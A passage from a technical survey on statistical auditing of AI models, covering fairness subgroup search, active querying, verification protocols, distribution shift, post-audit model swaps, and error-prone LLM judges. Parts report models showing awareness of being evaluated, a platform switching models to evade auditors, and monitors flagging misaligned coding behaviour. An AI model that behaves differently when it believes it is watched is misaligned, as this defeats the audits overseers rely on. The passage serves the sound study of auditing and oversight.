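If b is negative, the opposite prediction has accuracy 1/2 + 2s|b|. Finding the group with the largest weighted disparity is therefore equivalent to finding the best prediction of the model's decisions. For the classifier that approves only black men and white women, black women have a weighted disparity of 0.125, so predicting rejection for black women and approval for everyone else is right 75 per cent of the time.

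Agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case, even for conjunctions and linear rules. So, under standard assumptions about computation, no polynomial-time algorithm can find unfair groups defined by such rules on every population.

*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves that auditing groups defined by linear rules is hard even when the features are normally distributed. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends this to linear rules whose boundary passes through the centre of the population, so that every group is exactly half of it. In their construction, approvals and rejections alternate in noisy stripes along a secret direction, which gives one group a detectable disparity. If the decisions are random instead, no group has a disparity. An auditor who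 could reliably find the unfair group could tell the two cases apart, and so solve a cryptographic problem called Learning With Errors. If that problem takes nearly exponential time, as Huang and Juba assume, no polynomial-time auditor is guaranteed to find a group with even 1/k of the largest disparity when the number of features k is large.

The search may be much easier on real data. The equivalence also holds for each particular population, so if logistic regression can predict a model's decisions from protected attributes, it has found a disparity in that population. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search the Communities and Crime data.

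A failure found by such a heuristic is real evidence if the sample is large enough for the whole class. Otherwise, the auditor can recheck the one test the search found, which takes 738 fresh outputs at ε = 0.05, instead of drawing the 26,000 needed for a class with d = 10. If the search finds no failure, the auditor has no guarantee about the tests it didn't examine, however large the sample is. To certify that every test meets a limit, the auditor needs a method that provably finds the highest failure rate. That is easy for cut-offs on a score or a list of a million tests, but hard for 10²⁵⁰ prompts to a judge model.

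### When chosen queries beat random ones

An auditor who knows something about a model's structure can learn more from each query by choosing the inputs. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies the gap between two groups' approval rates for a deterministic classifier. The auditor knows the distribution of applicants and the class the classifier belongs to.

Suppose the classifier is a linear rule and a group's features are normally distributed. After rescaling the features, the group's approval rate depends only on the distance from its centre to the boundary and on which side the centre lies. The auditor can find where the boundary crosses each axis by binary search, which halves the remaining interval with every query, and then calculate the distance from the crossings. With ten features, Yan and Zhang's procedure estimates one group's approval rate to within one percentage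 point in about 260 queries. At δ = 0.05, the Chernoff-Hoeffding formula requires about 18,400 random queries for the same accuracy. However, binary search relies on consistent answers, so the auditor of a randomised model would have to repeat the queries near the boundary.

There is no such saving for rich classes in the worst case. Yan and Zhang prove that for any class with VC dimension d of at least 1,600 and any ε up to 0.025, there are a population and a classifier for which every method needs on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries. So when d is larger than 1/ε², as it would be for a large neural network, random sampling is within a constant factor of the best possible method.

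The benefit also depends on what the auditor is estimating. In *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024) write a classifier as a weighted sum of parity functions and search for the largest weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their method takes order 1/ε queries to estimate how often a small change to the input flips the decision, but order 1/ε² to estimate the gap between two groups, the same as random sampling.

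Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, tried active querying on black-box language models. They estimated the gap between two groups in how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. Their method trains two small language models to match all the scores received so far, one with the largest possible gap and the other with the smallest. It then queries the inputs on which the two disagree most. The table gives the number of queries after which the average error over 20 runs fell below the target. The stratified random sample drew separately from each group.

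| Audited model | Target error | Chosen queries | Stratified random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging occupations | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving came from a classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, which had a gap of about 0.14. For GPT-4.1-mini, the true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who reported a gap of zero without making any queries would have met the 0.05 target. Over the first 100 to 120 queries to that model, the method was less accurate than random sampling.

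These figures are average errors, not a confidence guarantee. The two small models also give an interval for the gap, which contained the true value more than 95 per cent of the time on the hate-speech data. Coverage was lower for GPT-4.1-mini, which is less similar to the small models. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the interval as a coverage guarantee when the two kinds of model differ this much.

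### Help from a party the auditor does not trust

A developer often has far more data and computing power than the auditor. In PAC verification, which Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues introduced in 2021, an untrusted party proposes a rule as the best in a class, and a verifier checks the claim with a small sample of its own. Because the best predictor of a model's decisions reveals the group with the largest disparity, a developer could use this protocol to show an auditor the worst group. If the developer lies, the auditor will, with high probability, either reject the claim or still get a group that is nearly the worst.

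Mutreja and Shafer give a protocol for unions of up to s intervals, for example of credit scores. The developer divides the scores into about s/ε ranges with equal shares of the population and reports a table of how approvals and rejections are distributed among them. This table is enough to find a nearly optimal union of intervals. The auditor only tests whether the table matches a fresh sample, which takes a number of observations proportional to the square root of the number of ranges, rather than to the number of ranges itself, as estimating the whole table would.

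The auditor's sample is then of order √s·ln(1/δ)/ε^2.5. For s = 100 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 18,000 observations, compared with 80,000 for an auditor without help. The bound for the developer's sample is of order s²/ε⁴, or 1.6 billion, so the protocol moves most of the sampling to the developer.

For every class with VC dimension d, Mutreja and Shafer prove that the verifier needs a sample of order at least √d/ε², even if the other party has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution exactly. Suppose the population is spread evenly over d points that the class shatters. In one case, every decision is a fair coin flip. In the other, the decisions at each point lean towards approval or rejection by a small amount proportional to ε. A dishonest developer can make the same claims in both cases, so the auditor has to tell the cases apart from the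 sample. The only usable difference is that, in the second case, two decisions at the same point agree more than half the time, by an amount of order ε². A sample of n decisions contains about n²/(2d) such pairs, so the extra agreement stands out from random variation only when n is at least of order √d/ε².

The protocol for unions of intervals matches this lower bound in its dependence on d, but help doesn't always reduce the sample that much. Goldwasser and colleagues found classes for which a verifier needs a sample nearly proportional to d if its final answer must be a rule from the class.

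## What breaks the guarantee: changed inputs, changed models and faulty judges

The bounds assume that the auditor draws inputs independently from the distribution that matters, that the model in use is the one the auditor tested, and that every recorded pass or failure is correct. Outputs that share an input aren't independent, but the auditor can correct for this by averaging the results on each input. Other violations of these assumptions are more serious because they add an error that doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

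### Changed inputs

Suppose the auditor draws inputs from P, but users send inputs from another distribution, Q. The total variation distance θ between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. It limits how far any failure rate can move. Both rates average the same failure probabilities, so

F_Q(t) − F_P(t) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))·p(t, x).

Only inputs that are more common under Q make a positive contribution. Since p(t, x) is at most 1, they contribute at most the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over those inputs, which equals θ. Exchanging P and Q gives the same limit on a fall in the rate. If the sample is large enough for the test class, then with probability at least 1 − δ every test in T satisfies

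|F̂(t) − F_Q(t)| ≤ ε + θ.

For example, suppose long conversations make up 10 per cent of a chatbot audit but 30 per cent of actual use, and nothing else differs. Then θ = 0.2. If the chatbot fails in 1 per cent of short conversations and 20 per cent of long ones, its failure rate is 2.9 per cent in the audit and 6.7 per cent in use. If the auditor observes a rate of 2.9 per cent in 738 outputs, the margin is five points, and the resulting range happens to include 6.7 per cent. With 4,611 outputs the margin shrinks to two points and the range excludes it, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the audit's failure rate but doesn't correct for the different mix of conversations.

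The actual gap is 3.8 points, well below the 20-point limit set by θ, because the failure probability varies by only 19 points between inputs. In general, the gap is at most θ times the difference between the highest and lowest failure probabilities. An auditor who knows the true shares can also correct the estimate by measuring the failure rate for each kind of conversation separately and weighting the two rates 70 to 30.

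No weighting can correct for inputs that the audit never draws. Suppose 2 per cent of real requests are of a kind missing from the audit. For a single test, 29,956 clean outputs give an upper limit of 0.01 per cent on the failure rate under P, but the upper limit on the failure rate in use is 2.01 per cent. Ten times as many clean outputs would lower the limit in use only to about 2.00 per cent.

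Developers often deliberately make their test inputs harder than ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations built around cases that existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average production traffic. For an estimate closer to real use, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had the new model write the final turn of each. An automated monitor flagged 34 of them, or 0.063 per cent, for serious misbehaviour. If the tasks were independent, the exact upper limit on the flag rate at δ = 0.05 would be about 0.084 per cent. But the card acknowledges that internal use differs from external use, and a distance of 0.001 between them could add another 0.1 percentage points to the limit.

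Recent models also show signs of recognising evaluations, so they may behave differently in an audit than in use. According to the system card, the evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum.

### Changed models

If the developer updates the model after the audit, the old sample gives no guarantee for the updated model, so the auditor needs a fresh sample after every update. For one test at ε = 0.05, 12 monthly audits that share δ = 0.05 need about 1,235 outputs each.

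Repeating the old questions on the updated model gives much less protection. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that declares which class of deterministic models it uses. The auditor queries the current model, and the platform may then switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers to those queries. The auditor is interested in the difference between two groups' approval rates, which can range from −1 to 1.

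Suppose the class contains every possible rule and the auditor has queried a tenth of each group. The platform can still approve everyone else in the first group and reject everyone else in the second, or do the reverse. The gap between the two groups' approval rates differs by 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 between these two choices. Before the audit, the gap could vary by 2, so the audit has narrowed the range by only a tenth. This result depends on how many people the auditor queried in each group but not on which people, so no strategy can do better than random sampling with the same numbers.

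Real model classes can't fit every possible rule, but large ones can often fit any answers on a limited set of inputs and still predict accurately elsewhere. Godinot and colleagues argue that random sampling is as hard to beat for these classes as for those that can fit every rule. Suppose the platform can match all the audited answers and, among the remaining people, approve either group and reject the other with an error rate of 2 per cent. With two equally large groups and a tenth of each queried, the possible gaps between the groups' approval rates still span at least 1.73.

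They tested this on three datasets with about 500 settings of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees. For each setting, they measured how well the models could fit random labels and how far the gap could shift after an audit of a tenth of the data. The two measures rose together on all three datasets. On income records for 22,268 people, linear models could barely shift the gap, while the settings that fitted random labels best could shift it by nearly the maximum. On records of 395 students, even linear models could fit much of the data and were harder to audit.

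The capacity of the model class doesn't matter for a frozen model, because the auditor never has to infer the model's answer on an input outside the sample. But here the developer picks a new model after seeing the audit inputs. The old answers constrain that choice only if, within the class, a model's answers on the sample limit its answers on other inputs.

Uniform convergence over the model class provides such a limit. If every model's observed failure rate is within ε of its true rate, two models that give the same answers on the sample have true rates within 2ε of each other. But the formula for a finite list requires about 2.2 billion outputs at ε = δ = 0.05 to cover every setting of a network with a million 16-bit weights, compared with 738 for a frozen network.

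*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers an owner who wants to move to a different class of models without changing the approval gap. The auditor knows the new class and has a sample of the old model's decisions. A weak audit finds one model in the new class with the same gap, and a strong audit finds all of them. Both are possible for any finite class, and a sample of order ln(N/δ)/ε² is enough for a weak audit of a class of N models.

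For infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu introduce the SP (statistical parity) dimension, which ignores differences between patterns that don't affect how the groups compare. Take two people from one group and one from the other. Linear rules on two features can produce all eight patterns of approvals for them, but only five different gaps between the groups' approval rates. The SP dimension is therefore log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3, whereas the VC dimension is 3. Ajarra and Basu state that a weak audit is possible exactly when the SP dimension is finite, and that the sample size is proportional to this dimension, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also state that classes with infinite VC dimension can't be audited in either sense.

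The second statement is too broad for weak audits. The class of all rules has infinite VC dimension, but it includes the rules that approve members of one group with incomes below a cut-off and reject everyone else. If incomes vary continuously, there is a cut-off for every gap from 0 to 1. These rules have d = 1, so fewer than 9,000 records from each group are enough to match the old gap to within five points at δ = 0.05. But if the owner, rather than the auditor, picks the replacement from a class with infinite VC dimension, the new model can match the old gap perfectly on the sample and have a completely different gap in the population.

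For a randomised model, repeating old questions isn't even a reliable check for changes, because an unchanged model may answer differently the second time. The auditor has to compare distributions of outputs. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, do this with a betting scheme like the one used to search for weak groups. Each new prompt goes to both the original and the current model, and a scoring function rates the two responses, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, then bets on a difference between the new scores b and b′. The wealth is multiplied by

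(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(r),

where r is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If the averages of φ(b) and φ(b′) differ by at most r, this factor is at most (1 + r)/exp(r) on average, which never exceeds 1. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 per cent, however long the monitoring continues.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three language models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. With r = 0, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80 per cent of runs, using no more than 2,000 prompts. When only the random seed differed, false alarms stayed below 5 per cent. However, the bets depend only on the scores, not on the prompts. If an update turned the even model into the uneven one, the test could not detect the change, because the two models' pass/fail scores have the same distribution.

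### Faulty judges

When a language model judges the outputs, uniform convergence guarantees only that the observed rate is close to the rate the same judge would report on the whole distribution. That rate can be far from the true failure rate F. Let FP be the judge's false-positive rate, the share of good outputs it flags, and FN its false-negative rate, the share of failures it misses. The judge flags a share 1 − FN of the failures and a share FP of everything else, so the observed rate tends to

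O = F·(1 − FN) + (1 − F)·FP.

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of good outputs (FP) and misses 10 per cent of failures (FN). In 100,000 outputs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good outputs on average. The observed rate is 1.09 per cent, almost 11 times the true rate, and 92 per cent of the flags are false alarms. A model that never failed would still have an observed rate of 1 per cent on average.

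If the auditor knows both error rates, the equation gives

F = (O − FP)/(1 − FP − FN).

When failures are rare, this correction requires a precise value of FP. If the auditor knows only that FP is between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, the example is consistent with any true rate from 0 to 0.66 per cent. By a normal approximation, estimating FP to within 0.05 percentage points at δ = 0.05 takes about 152,000 good outputs checked by hand.

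Having people check only the flagged outputs takes much less work. In the example, 1,089 checks would remove all the false alarms and leave the 90 failures that the judge caught, but the auditor still wouldn't know how many failures the judge missed. To estimate FN to within five percentage points with the Chernoff-Hoeffding formula, the auditor needs 738 failures found independently of the judge. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, people would have to read about 738,000 randomly chosen outputs to find that many.

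Searching over many judge prompts can make the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 prompts look for different failures, each with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, but the prompts' false-positive rates range from 0.1 to 3 per cent. With a large sample, the prompt with the highest observed failure rate will be one of those with the highest false-positive rates, and drawing more outputs doesn't prevent this.

Comparisons between models are more robust. If a judge has the same error rates on two models, FP cancels and the difference between the observed rates is (F₁ − F₂)·(1 − FP − FN). In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a false-positive rate of 0.063 per cent would explain all 34 flags for GPT-6 Astra. It wouldn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model in the comparison, received 73 flags on the same tasks, unless the monitor made more mistakes on that model. The monitor has a higher severity level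 for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI reports has only ever been triggered by false positives and synthetic tests.

### Checking a verifier on a model that rarely fails

Developers also use automated judges, often called verifiers, to train models and choose among their outputs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a verifier becomes harder to check as the model it scores improves. The paper considers tasks with two requirements, such as giving a correct maths answer and putting it in a box. One verifier scores only the format.

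A common measure of a verifier is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random successful output above a random failed one, with ties counted as half. Let q be the share of failed outputs that have the right format and fail only because the answer is wrong. Then

AUC = (1 − q)·A_own + q·A_cross,

where A_own compares successes with format failures, and A_cross compares them with wrong answers in the right format. A perfect format verifier has A_own = 1. But it can't distinguish a correct boxed answer from a wrong one, so A_cross = 1/2 and its AUC is 1 − q/2. As the model learns the format, q approaches 1 and the AUC of a perfect verifier falls towards 1/2, the value for random guessing.

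This happened on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training raised the share of outputs in the right format from 42 to 98 per cent, and q rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The format verifier's AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.506, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the verifier had stopped working, although its A_own was still a nearly perfect 0.995.

The auditor can measure A_own directly by drawing m failed outputs at random, having people label why each one failed, and using only the format failures. Cieślak and Łubiński prove that, for a fixed set of successful outputs, the estimate is within ε of A_own with probability at least 1 − δ if

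m·(1 − q) ≥ max{8·ln(2/δ), ln(4/δ)/ε²}.

The left-hand side is the expected number of format failures among the m outputs. At ε = δ = 0.05 it must be at least about 1,753, which takes about 2,090 labelled failures at q = 0.16 and 43,800 at q = 0.96. They also prove that any estimator using such a sample needs m·(1 − q) to be at least ln(1/(4δ))/(24ε²). That is only about 27 here, far below 1,753, but both bounds on m grow in proportion to 1/(1 − q) as the model improves.

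Sometimes a trained model no longer produces the violations needed to test the verifier. In another experiment, language models designed heart-signal processing programs that had to stay within time and memory limits. After training, the Llama models broke these limits in none of the sets of outputs that could be evaluated, so no number of labels on fresh outputs would have shown whether the verifier could still detect a violation.

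The remedy is to add failures from an earlier model or construct them deliberately. If the auditor measures the AUC on two mixtures with known shares q₁ and q₂, the two equations give

A_own = (q₂·AUC₁ − q₁·AUC₂)/(q₂ − q₁).

With shares of 0.2 and 0.8, an error of up to 0.01 in each AUC causes an error of at most 0.017 in A_own, however rarely the current model fails. This assumes the verifier scores the added failures the same way as failures that occur in use. When Cieślak and Łubiński applied an estimate to a different distribution of outputs, the true A_own fell from 0.965 to 0.821 and their forecast of the AUC was off by 0.101.

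Retraining a good verifier because of the misleading AUC can make it worse. In the heart-signal experiment, Cieślak and Łubiński took perfect verifiers of the time and memory limits and retrained them on the improved models' outputs, labelled only for overall success. On the original models' outputs, the AUC for detecting violations then fell from 1.00 to between 0.88 and 0.91 for small neural networks, and to between 0.52 and 0.57 for boosted trees. Programs chosen with the retrained verifiers also broke the limits more often. The AUC stayed at 1.00 when the retraining data had labels for the limits themselves and included outputs from the original models.
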